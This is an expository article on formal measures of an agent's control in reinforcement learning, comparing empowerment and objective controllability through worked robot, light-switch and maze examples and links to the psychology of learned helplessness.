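# Formal definitions of controllability in reinforcement learning: empowerment, objective controllability and how they relate

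## What is being asked when we ask how much an agent controls?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by trying actions, observing how its surroundings change, and adjusting what it does next. People who build such agents, and psychologists who borrow the mathematics, often want to know how much an agent can control from its current situation. For example, a robot in a hallway with open doors has more control over where it will be in a minute than the same robot in a locked cupboard. Measuring that difference requires a formal definition of control, and the literature has several.

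Most of them belong to one of two families. Empowerment scores control by how much information an agent's behaviour can carry into the future. Objective controllability scores it by how much an agent gains, when it has to reach a randomly drawn goal, from knowing which goal that is. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. Objective controllability is much newer, and the comparison between the two rests largely on work from 2025 and 2026. (Control engineers use "controllability" for something else again. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out, in control theory the word refers to the dimension of a space, which is a whole number, whereas empowerment can take any value from zero up.)

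### States, actions and policies

The usual model, the Markov decision process, divides the world into an agent and an environment. The agent learns and makes decisions, and the environment comprises "everything outside the agent" (*Finite Markov Decision Processes*). At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A Markov decision process normally also has rewards, which are numbers that score how well the agent is doing. Measures of control start without rewards because the aim is to describe what an agent could bring about before anyone has specified a goal.

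A robot operates in a row of three rooms: a kitchen, a hall and a study. It can go left, stay, or go right. The door from the hall to the study sticks and opens only eight times in ten.

| Robot is in | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | hall |
| hall | kitchen | hall | study (0.8) or hall (0.2) |
| study | hall | study | study |

The bad door makes this environment stochastic, meaning that results are partly random. Without the door it would be deterministic, and an action would always have the same result.

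A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "flip a coin between left and right". The horizon K is the number of steps we look ahead. If the robot starts in the hall and always goes right, it is in the study with probability 0.8 after one step and 0.96 after two, because it can try the door again if the first attempt fails.

Often there is no natural last step, so the total reward can be infinite. MIT's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) give the standard example, in which one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the second policy is better. The remedy is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

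Another reading of γ is more useful for questions of control. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) treats γ as setting a random stopping time. After each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, and the outcome is the state in which it stops. The process stops after 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is two steps for γ = 0.5 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.5, the robot that starts in the hall and always goes right has an 8/9 chance of stopping in the study.

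### Measuring dependence in bits

If an agent is in control, what happens next depends on what it does. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a measure of dependence, and it begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none.

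Now imagine a light switch with bad wiring. The lamp should be on when the switch is up and off when it is down, but one time in ten it does the opposite. Someone sets the switch by flipping a fair coin. To a person who can't see the switch, the lamp is as uncertain as the coin: 1 bit. To a person who can see it, the only uncertainty left is whether the wiring has misfired, and that is the nine-in-ten coin again, 0.47 bits. Seeing the switch has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. This difference is the mutual information,

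I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where X is the switch, Y is the lamp, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known.

For an agent to have control, the outcome must vary, or H(Y) is zero, and it must vary with the action, or H(Y|X) equals H(Y). A study of causal learning, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), separates these conditions with "star machines" that children choose between. One machine's output is controllable but never varies, another's varies but the child can't control it, and a third's is both variable and controllable. Only the third has positive mutual information between the child's action and the machine's output.

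Mutual information has a drawback as a measure of control. It depends on habits. If the person at the switch leaves it up nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits, though nobody has touched the wiring. To describe the wiring alone, one takes the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

This is the channel capacity. For the switch, the best pattern is an even split, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. In communication engineering, capacity is the highest rate at which messages can be sent over a noisy line with an error rate as low as one likes. Here the agent's behaviour replaces the message, and its future replaces the received signal.

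Two variables can also share mutual information without one causing the other. Umbrellas and rain share plenty, but picking up an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Salge and colleagues therefore take the probabilities from interventions, in which they set the action regardless of what the circumstances would have suggested and record what follows. In a Markov decision process, p(s′|s,a) already describes the result of such an intervention.

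If the robot in the hall picks its three actions equally often, the mutual information between its action and the next room is 1.32 bits. Using the unreliable door a little less often raises this to 1.34 bits, which is the capacity. If the door were reliable, each action would always lead to a different room, and the capacity would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

### The environment, the agent and the agent's beliefs

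The 1.34 bits describe the hall and hold for any robot with those three actions, including one that only turns left. That robot's actions carry no information, since an observer who knows the robot learns nothing from watching it act. How much control the environment allows is therefore separate from how much of it a particular agent uses. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment's objective controllability in a given state as the upper limit on the degree of control an agent can reach by learning. Ji, Levine and colleagues make a related distinction between "being in control", like a hiker at a peak with many trails leading down, and "actively exerting control", like the same hiker picking a trail and walking down it.

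What an agent can do also depends on what it knows. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, work through a maze with two arms, one holding cheese and the other an electric shock, placed at random. The agent can enter the left arm, enter the right arm, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once in an arm it cannot leave. Before the visit to the cue, left and right are as good as one action, because each gives cheese or shock at even odds, and the capacity from the agent's action to its next observation is 1 bit. After the visit all three actions lead to different, predictable observations and the capacity is 1.58 bits. Nobody has moved the cheese. (An agent that goes straight into an arm ends up with 0 bits, whichever of the two it finds there.)

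An agent's preferences further narrow its options. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from Polani in which a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option. They would like to measure what an agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but acknowledge that they have no working definition of such a measure.

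How much control an agent believes it has is a separate quantity. Suppose the robot believes the study door is locked. In its model, going right is then the same as staying put, so the capacity from the hall is 1 bit. If it believes the door always works, the capacity is 1.58 bits. The true capacity is 1.34 bits. The same formula gives all three values, using either the real transition probabilities or those in the agent's model. Wilson and colleagues call the results objective and subjective empowerment, respectively. The same mathematics can therefore serve both engineering and psychology. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) apply it to psychology in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* by assuming that people know, or believe they know, how their environment works.

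The psychology review *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) defines perceived control as a belief in one's ability to exert control, and objective control as an actual link between actions and outcomes. People who wrongly believe they have control still motivate themselves to act, while people who have control but believe they don't can become helpless. The terminology is confusing. Skinner's *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (1996) sorted more than 100 terms, partly by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or the experience of control. The machine-learning literature adds to the confusion. When Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues write of an agent's "subjective" degree of control, they mean its competence, while Wilson and colleagues mean its beliefs.

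In the comparison below, empowerment and objective controllability mostly measure what the environment allows. Both use the true transition probabilities to determine what the best possible agent could do from a given state. Competence becomes relevant in the experiments on learning agents, and belief matters little.

### Three choices behind every definition

Computing how much an agent controls requires a starting state, the true probabilities, and three decisions: what counts as the agent's choice, what counts as the outcome, and how to score the outcome's dependence on the choice. Most of the differences between published definitions, including those within a single family, come from these decisions.

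**The agent's choice.** *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three versions of this choice in earlier work on empowerment: the next action, a sequence of actions, or a label that picks out a whole policy. A fixed sequence is open-loop, meaning that the agent carries it out without observing the states it reaches. A closed-loop policy reacts to those states, and it is called a skill if the agent selects it by its label at the start and then follows it. The difference matters when there is noise. Suppose a robot in the hall follows the closed-loop policy "Try the study door; if it opens, stay in the study, and if it sticks, go to the kitchen." Two steps later, the robot is in the study or the kitchen, never in the hall. No fixed sequence that begins with the door can guarantee that. Objective controllability uses a fourth version, in which the goal varies and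 the policy responds to it.

**The outcome** can be the next state, the state at step K, the state at a random stopping time (the discounted future) or the whole trajectory. If the robot starts in the kitchen and chooses between "stay, then right" and "right, then stay", it ends in the hall either way. It therefore controls 0 bits if the outcome is the state at step 2, but 1 bit if the outcome is the whole trajectory.

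How finely one describes the outcome also matters. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes the outcome to be the agent's observable future, so an effect the agent can't perceive doesn't count. If the description is too detailed, too much counts as control. The maze with the cheese comes from a software package in which the agent observes its position, reward and context together, 24 combinations in all. With this description, every action leads to its own set of observations, so the capacity is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything, and Wilson and colleagues had to build a smaller maze to see any change. Ji, Lin and colleagues restrict the outcome to selected variables for a similar reason, because an agent could otherwise score highly by repeatedly changing something it controls but that serves no purpose.

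The main options for the **score** are bits and success rates. In the faulty switch example, suppose someone requests a particular lamp state. An agent that hears the request correctly delivers that state 90% of the time, while an agent acting on a random request delivers it 50% of the time, so hearing the request raises the agent's success rate by 40 percentage points. With worse wiring, where the lamp is right only 75% of the time, the gain is 25 points, and the capacity drops from 0.53 bits to 0.19. Both scores are higher for the better switch, but the worse wiring reduces the gain in success by a bit more than a third and the capacity by almost two thirds.

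How much an agent controls also depends on what counts as success. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz consider an agent that has to wait in some state before it learns its goal, and prove that the best place to wait depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. To maximise expected reward, it should wait where it has many distinct actions. To maximise its chance of a guaranteed reward, it should wait where it can reach the most next states with certainty, and to maximise its chance of having any possibility of reward, where it can possibly reach the most next states. From the hall, the robot can be sure of reaching two rooms and has a chance of reaching three.

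## What does empowerment measure over one step?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in two papers because they wanted a utility function (a score that marks some situations as better than others) that nobody would have to redesign for every new system and task. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) argues from biology. Natural selection works mainly through the deaths of animals that choose badly, which seems too sparse a form of feedback to explain how well animals cope, so they may have more immediate feedback as well. A score that provided it would have to be local, so that an animal could work it out without a long history or knowledge of the whole world, and universal, so that it applied to any body in any surroundings.

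More sugar around a bacterium, a higher rank for a chimpanzee in its group and more money in a person's bank account all leave their owners with more options, but each of these measures is too specific to apply generally. Players of the board game Othello similarly found that it helps to have more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv state the idea as a rule of thumb in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

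Counting moves works in Othello because each move leads to a different position. In other environments, two actions may have the same result, or one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore used channel capacity, which accounts for both cases.

### The definition

The one-step empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s),

where A is the agent's next action and S′ is the state that follows. (The 2005 papers define it for a sequence of n actions, and this is the case n = 1.) Written out in full, the mutual information is

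I(A;S′|s) = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s) ],

with p(s′|s) standing for the probability of s′ averaged over the actions, each weighted by p(a). The fraction compares how likely an outcome is after a particular action with how likely it is when the action is unknown. If the action makes no difference, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

Because empowerment takes the maximum over every action distribution p(a), it doesn't depend on the agent's own policy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They replace the controller with a source of randomness independent of everything else in the system, so any trace of that randomness in the agent's later sensor readings must have come through its actions. Wilson and colleagues call the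 freedom to try every p(a) the "free choice assumption".

The p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to measure empowerment, and an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't have to choose its actions from it. For example, the robot in the row of three rooms has an empowerment of 1 bit in the kitchen, 1.34 bits in the hall and 1 bit in the study. If it always heads for the state with the highest empowerment, it goes to the hall and stays there, repeating the same action. Its actions then carry no information, although actions drawn from the maximising p(a) would carry 1.34 bits.

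The formula also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls this version context-dependent and contrasts it with a context-free one, which uses a single channel averaged over all states. For example, suppose two rooms have reliable light switches, but "up" turns the lamp on in one room and off in the other. An agent that can tell the rooms apart has 1 bit of empowerment in each. If it can't, and is equally likely to be in either, "up" and "down" both give an even chance of light, so its context-free empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues report that context-free empowerment never exceeds the average of the state-by-state values.

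### Reliable, unreliable and useless actions

In a deterministic environment the calculation is short. Once the action is known, nothing about the next state is uncertain, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S′). Entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, which gives

E(s) = log₂(number of distinct next states).

From the study, the robot can go left into the hall, stay, or push right against the wall. Staying and pushing both leave it where it was, so the three actions have two results and the empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The robot reaches the maximum by going left half the time, with the other half split in any way between staying and pushing. Klyubin and his colleagues say that actions with the same effect form one "logical action".

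Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a grid world where the agent can step in four directions or stand still. Away from walls, these actions have five possible results, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a ten-by-ten maze, they found one-step values from 1 bit, where walls leave only one way out, up to the same 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a small room has the same one-step empowerment as one in an open field if the walls are just out of reach, which is a reason to look several steps ahead.

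With noise, H(S′|A) is no longer zero. For the faulty light switch, it is h(0.1) for either setting, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The empowerment is therefore 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits.

A 1% error rate lowers a switch's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.92 bits, and a 40% error rate lowers it to 0.03. At 50% it is zero. Above that it rises again, because a switch that does the opposite of what it should nine times in ten is as useful, to anyone who knows about the fault, as one that works nine times in ten. Relabelling the actions doesn't change empowerment either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a practical example from Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in which shuffling the key bindings of an interface for assisting a user leaves the information from the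 user's commands to the next state unchanged. Empowerment describes the best possible user, so it doesn't reflect the difficulty for someone who hasn't learned the new layout.

The last case is an agent whose actions have no effect. Klyubin and colleagues write that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if it always perceives the same result. Empowerment is also 0 bits if a hundred buttons all trigger the same lottery, because H(S′) and H(S′|A) are equal. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death this way, since all of an agent's actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten it. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids predators without being told that they are bad.

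### Computing the maximum

Most noisy channels are more complicated than the light switch, so the best p(a) has to be found by numerical search. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto found independently in 1972.

1. Give every action the same probability. (Other starting points work too, as long as no action starts at zero, because the algorithm can never bring it back.)
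2. Give each action a score, d(a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s) ]. The score is high if the action's results stand out from the average result.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average score, which is the mutual information, barely changes.

Salge and colleagues write the factor in step 3 as exp(d), which is correct when d is computed with natural logarithms. If d is in bits, the factor is 2^d.

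The robot's hall, where the study door opens eight times in ten, is a suitable test. If the three actions are equally likely, the robot ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.333, in the hall with 0.4 and in the study with 0.267. The scores are then

- left: log₂(1/0.333) = 1.585
- stay: log₂(1/0.4) = 1.322
- right: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.267) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) = 1.268 − 0.2 = 1.068

Left does best because only one action leads to the kitchen. A robot in the hall may have stayed there or may have failed to open the door, and that ambiguity lowers the scores of the other two actions. The multipliers for step 3 are 3, 2.5 and 2.10. Two rounds give these values:

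| | p at start | score | p after round 1 | score | p after round 2 | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.333 | 1.585 | 0.395 | 1.340 | 0.395 | 1.342 |
| stay | 0.333 | 1.322 | 0.329 | 1.380 | 0.338 | 1.353 |
| right | 0.333 | 1.068 | 0.276 | 1.297 | 0.268 | 1.328 |
| mutual information (bits) | | 1.325 | | 1.341 | | 1.342 |

The probability of staying falls slightly in the first round and rises in the second. By then the robot tries the door less often, so finding it in the hall is better evidence that it chose to stay. The probabilities settle at 0.394, 0.342 and 0.264.

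The scores also give an upper bound on the capacity, which can never be higher than the largest score. After two rounds, the capacity must therefore lie between 1.342 and 1.353 bits. At the maximum, all the actions in use have the same score, and any action with a lower score has probability zero. If the robot had a fourth action, "stumble", that left it in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, that action's score at the maximum would be 0.34, against 1.34 for the others. The algorithm would push its probability towards zero, and the hall's empowerment would stay the same. An extra action does not increase empowerment if its results are only a random mixture of results the agent can already produce.

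Unreliable actions can reduce empowerment far below its theoretical maximum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and computed their capacities with this algorithm. An agent that could reliably pick any of the five outcomes would have 2.32 bits of empowerment, but the average was 0.585 bits.

### What the agent senses

In the 2005 definition, the outcome variable is the agent's own sensor reading, not the state of the world. S′ can replace it only if the agent senses the whole state. Klyubin and his colleagues chose this deliberately. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* they consider a person who turns the page of a book with the left hand or the right. Both actions leave the same page visible, but they differ in what the person feels and sees along the way. Similarly, a neurosurgeon might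 notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but that control doesn't count towards the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result.

Empowerment can change a lot with the robot's sensors. Suppose the robot in the hall has a fourth action, which flips a lamp. If it senses only its position, flipping the lamp and staying put are the same logical action, and its empowerment remains 1.34 bits. If it also senses the lamp, its empowerment rises to 1.82 bits, although it can't go anywhere new.

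Klyubin and colleagues saw the same effect in their grid world when they added a box that the agent could push. Over five steps, an agent that sensed only its own position had an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. When it also sensed the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, with higher values nearer the box. When the box couldn't be moved, sensing it made no difference.

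*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that features irrelevant to control, such as the weather outside the window, drop out of the empowerment value, so a sensor that picks them up doesn't change the score. But a variable that the agent can't influence may still matter if it explains why actions fail. Suppose the study door jams at random one time in five, whether or not the robot tries it, and the robot can sense the jam. When the door is free, a robot that is still in the hall must have chosen to stay. Sensing the jam therefore raises the hall's empowerment from 1.34 to 1.45 bits.

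A sensor can also record so much that empowerment becomes useless, as in the first version of the maze with the cheese. If the robot records its own last action, every room scores 1.58 bits, and so would a space where the robot could not move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful and well informed that no situation looks better to them than any other.

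### Control over things nobody cares about

One objection to this dependence on sensed variables is that it can inflate empowerment with results that don't matter for the task. Suppose both of the hall's doors are locked, and the robot has ten lamps that it can sense and flip one at a time. It has eleven possible results, ten flips and no change, so its empowerment is 3.46 bits. With two open doors and no lamps, its empowerment was 1.34 bits. If what matters is getting to the kitchen, this ranking is backwards.

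Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this as a theorem. In their setting, a person has several possible goals, and an assistant decides which of two control panels works. One panel has a button for each of N goals, and the other has m toggles that don't affect any goal. Over one step, the first panel gives the person log₂(N+1) bits of empowerment and the second gives log₂(m+1), where the extra 1 counts the option of doing nothing. With four goals and seven toggles, that is 2.32 bits for the buttons and 3 for the toggles. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore enable the toggle panel, leaving the person unable to achieve any of the four goals. Adding more toggles can make the gap arbitrarily large. They give the everyday example of a room, where people care about whether it is clean but not about where each particle of dust lies.

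Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, and they base their measure of human power on goals instead. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) seeks to measure how much control people lose when they take advice from an AI system. The paper credits empowerment with needing no assumptions about which rewards are likely and with not counting good luck as control. But a loss in bits doesn't show what people can still attain by their own standards, so the paper uses empowerment only as a sanity check.

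Klyubin and his colleagues noted this property in 2005. They observed that if an animal in permanent darkness could produce a flash visible to its own eyes, empowerment would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. That is defensible for their purpose, since a flash that is useless now may become useful later. It is much harder to defend when a person with particular goals depends on the result.

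Learning programs can exploit the same gap. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes agents that learn a set of skills by maximising the mutual information between a skill's label and what happens next. An agent can satisfy that objective by lifting its arm 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another. A second program, which predicts the label from the outcome, can distinguish these movements even though they are practically identical. In one example, all the skills amounted to turning clockwise. The paper adds noise to the second program's input so that only larger differences count.

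Noise doesn't solve the problem of the ten lamps, because they are easy to tell apart. A more direct solution is to restrict the outcome to chosen variables, as Ji, Lin and colleagues do. For an agent that should concentrate on moving around, Salge and colleagues suggest computing empowerment from its location sensor alone. The locked hall with ten lamps then has 0 bits and the open hall has 1.34, which is the sensible order.

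Recent work on skill learning also discourages skills from affecting variables other than their targets. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, which maximises the mutual information between skills and their target variables while minimising the information between skills and the remaining variables. The paper's own approach also aims to control specific variables with few side effects, and it works with skill-learning methods that don't use mutual information.

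Restricting the outcome answers the objection, but somebody then has to decide which variables matter. Klyubin and his colleagues had hoped to avoid that kind of case-by-case design. The choice can also be wrong. For example, a robot scored only on its position gets no credit for being able to reach the one lamp that somebody needs.

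## What does objective controllability measure over one step?

Psychologists defined control long before empowerment was proposed, and they started from an outcome that clearly mattered, an electric shock. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe an experiment they ran in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group got the same number, length and pattern of shocks as a partner in the first, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks. A day later, all the dogs went into a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs in the second group never escaped, while the other two groups readily learned to. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference between them had to come from control.

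To say exactly what the second group lacked, Maier and Seligman compare two probabilities. A response R controls an outcome O if

p(O|R) ≠ p(O|not R),

and the outcome is uncontrollable if the two are equal for every response the animal makes. Learning theorists had usually considered only the first probability, which is how often the outcome follows the response. That isn't enough. A shock might stop just after a dog in the second group turned its head, but shocks stopped just as often when it hadn't. As Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, point out, an animal that ignores what happens without the act can't tell whether the act causes the outcome or merely coincides with it.

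Under this definition, an animal can also control an outcome by not responding. If food always comes when the animal withholds a particular response, and never when it makes that response, the animal has full control over the food. Success on an unsolvable puzzle is uncontrollable in the same sense as the shocks, because a student who answers "left" is correct as often as one who answers "right".

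What the animal believes is a separate matter. Maier and Seligman cite experiments by Glass and Singer in which students worked through loud noise. The experimenters gave some of them a button, said falsely that it would stop the noise, and asked them not to press it. Nobody did, and these students performed as well as others who really could switch the noise off. By the definition above they had no control at all. (The explanation of helplessness has since changed. Baratta and colleagues now think that animals learn that they have control, rather than that they lack it. The definition has stayed the same.)

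Under this definition, each outcome is either controllable or not. A response that raises the chance of food from 20% to 50% counts as control, as does one that raises it from 0% to 100%. To rank whole situations by how controllable they are, we need a number for the degree of control and a way to combine many outcomes.

### Readiness for a goal not yet announced

Objective controllability measures how well the agent could produce each outcome if given it as a goal, whereas empowerment measures how many reliably distinguishable outcomes the agent's actions can produce.

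*Internality and the internalisation of failure* (2021), a study of how people explain their own successes and failures, describes controllability as the extent to which the available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly and reliably enough, without using too many resources. An uncontrollable environment can be pleasant for a while, but an agent there can't respond well to a new threat or opportunity, which is a practical reason to care about requests that nobody has made yet.

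Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz define the sense of control as the degree of "a priori readiness to collect rewards that have yet to be ...". The agent waits in some state until it learns of a goal, drawn at random from the possible states, and then has one step to reach it. Because speed doesn't matter over a single step and actions carry no penalty, the measure depends only on how reliably the agent can reach the goal.

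The definition comes from work on people, but it applies to any agent. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues treat the one-step task as the simplest case of a theory about learning programs. They score success over several steps in three ways, which are the same when there is only one step.

### Goal sensitivity

Suppose an agent in state s has a policy that depends on its goal. Let J(s,g;g′) be the probability that it lands in g when it is pursuing g′. Its goal-reaching value is its average success when it pursues the right goal:

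J(s) = (1/N_s) Σ_g J(s,g;g),

where N_s is the number of states, and so of possible goals. Its goal sensitivity is

C(s) = (1/N_s²) Σ_g Σ_g′ [ J(s,g;g) − J(s,g;g′) ].

The first term in each bracket is how often the agent reaches g when it pursues g, and the second is how often it reaches g when it pursues g′. C is therefore the agent's average gain in success rate from being given the true goal rather than a random one. Objective controllability, C*(s), is the largest C that any policy can achieve from s.

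Suppose the robot in the hall, with its unreliable study door, takes the obvious action for each goal. It then ends up in each room with these probabilities:

| Robot pursues | kitchen | hall | study |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| study | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The diagonal entries are the success rates with the right goal, and they average J = 0.933. With a random goal, all nine cells are equally likely, so the success rate is their average, 3/9 or 0.333. The goal sensitivity is the difference, C = 0.6.

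The nine cells add up to 3 because each row adds up to 1. Whatever room the robot is trying to reach, it ends up in exactly one. The same is true of any one-step environment, so

Σ_g J(s,g;g′) = 1 for every g′.

Summing over the N_s possible values of g′ gives N_s, and dividing by N_s² gives 1/N_s. That is the average of the second term in C, whatever the policy. The average of the first term is J, so C = J − 1/N_s, or

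J = C + 1/N_s.

The 1/N_s is the score of an agent whose actions don't depend on the goal. A robot that always goes left succeeds whenever the goal is the kitchen, which is one time in three. A robot that picks its actions by rolling a die also succeeds one time in three.

Because J and C differ by a constant, the policy with the most control is also the best at reaching a random goal. C is still useful because it is zero when the agent succeeds only by luck. A success rate of 0.5 is pure luck with two possible goals but takes a good deal of control with ten. Since C subtracts the success rate expected from luck, its highest possible value is 1 − 1/N_s, which is 0.667 for three rooms. The hall would reach this value if the door always opened.

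C can also be negative. If the robot stays put when the goal is the kitchen and goes left for any other goal, it never succeeds, so J = 0 and C = −0.333. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues call a policy consistent if the agent reaches each goal g at least as often when pursuing g as when pursuing any other goal. A consistent policy never has a negative C. An agent can easily make its policy consistent by using, for each goal, whichever of its existing behaviours reaches that goal most often. The identity J = C + 1/N_s holds for inconsistent policies too.

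C can be zero because the actions make no difference or because the agent ignores its goal. Taking the maximum over policies removes the second possibility, so C* depends only on the environment.

### The best policy for one step

Over one step, finding the best policy is easy. For a goal g, the agent's success is an average of p(g|s,a) over its actions, weighted by how often it chooses each one. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the agent does best by always choosing the action most likely to lead to g. Averaging over goals gives

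J*(s) = (1/N_s) Σ_s′ max over a of p(s′|s,a),

and C*(s) = J*(s) − 1/N_s. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz call the maximum inside the sum the reachability of s′. Where empowerment generally needs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, here one only has to pick out the largest probability for each next state and add them up.

From the hall, the reachabilities are 1, 1 and 0.8, so J* = 0.933 and C* = 0.6, and the policy in the table was therefore already the best one. From the kitchen or the study, the robot can reach two rooms with certainty and cannot reach the third, so J* = 0.667 and C* = 0.333. C*, like empowerment, is therefore higher in the hall than in the other two rooms.

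In a deterministic environment, every reachability is 0 or 1. If the agent can reach n states, J* is n/N_s and C* is (n − 1)/N_s. If a hundred buttons all trigger the same lottery, the reachabilities are the lottery's probabilities, which add up to 1, so C* is 0. Relabelling the actions changes neither C* nor empowerment.

### How distinct the actions are

C* can also be written in terms of actions. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues adapt a result from *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* (2025), a preprint by Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, to show that

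C*(s) = (1/N_s) Σ_a Δ(a;s),

where Δ(a;s) measures how distinct action a is from the others. To compute it, take the states that a is more likely to reach than any other action is. For each of these states, find the gap between a's probability of reaching it and the probability under every available action, a itself included. Add up the gaps and divide by the number of actions, N_a:

Δ(a;s) = (1/N_a) Σ_a′ Σ_s′ |p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a′)|,

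where s′ runs only over the states for which a is best. If two actions tie for a state, a fixed ordering decides which of them gets it.

We can check that the two routes agree using the light switch that works nine times in ten. Suppose there are three states: a starting state to which the agent can't return in one step, lamp on, and lamp off. Their reachabilities are 0, 0.9 and 0.9, so J* = 1.8/3 = 0.6 and C* = 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267. For the other route, the best action for lamp on is "up", which has a probability of 0.9 against 0.1 for "down". The gap is 0.8 with "down" and 0 with itself, so averaging over the two actions gives Δ = 0.8/2 = 0.4. Lamp off gives the same Δ for "down", and the starting state adds 0. The Δ values sum to 0.8, and dividing by three states gives 0.267 again.

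The two routes agree because the formula sums, over all next states, the gap between each state's reachability and its average probability across the actions. The reachabilities add up to N_s J*, and the averages add up to 1 because every action leads to some next state. The difference, N_s J* − 1, equals N_s C*.

No single Δ can exceed 1 − 1/N_a, because an action is never distinct from itself. A Δ also depends on which other actions are available. In the study, pushing against the wall has the same effect as staying. If the ordering puts staying before pushing, Δ is 0.667 for going left, 0.333 for staying and 0 for pushing. Without the push, going left and staying would each have a Δ of 0.5. The sum is 1 either way, so a duplicate action doesn't change C*.

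Adding 1 to the sum gives an effective number of actions. This number is 2 in the study and 1.8 for the faulty switch. In the hall, the values are 0.667 for left, 0.6 for stay and 0.533 for right. They sum to 1.8, so the hall has 2.8 effective actions.

The older definition from psychology is a special case. Suppose an animal can respond or refrain, and the next state is either food or no food. The formula then reduces to

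C* = ½ |p(O|R) − p(O|not R)|.

This is zero exactly when Maier and Seligman would call the food uncontrollable. It also provides the missing ranking, since raising the chance of food from 20% to 50% scores 0.15 and raising it from 0% to 100% scores 0.5. With more actions and outcomes, C* is still zero only if each next state has the same probability whichever action the agent takes.

### Which goals count

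These results rest on the assumptions that there are finitely many states and actions, every state is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely.

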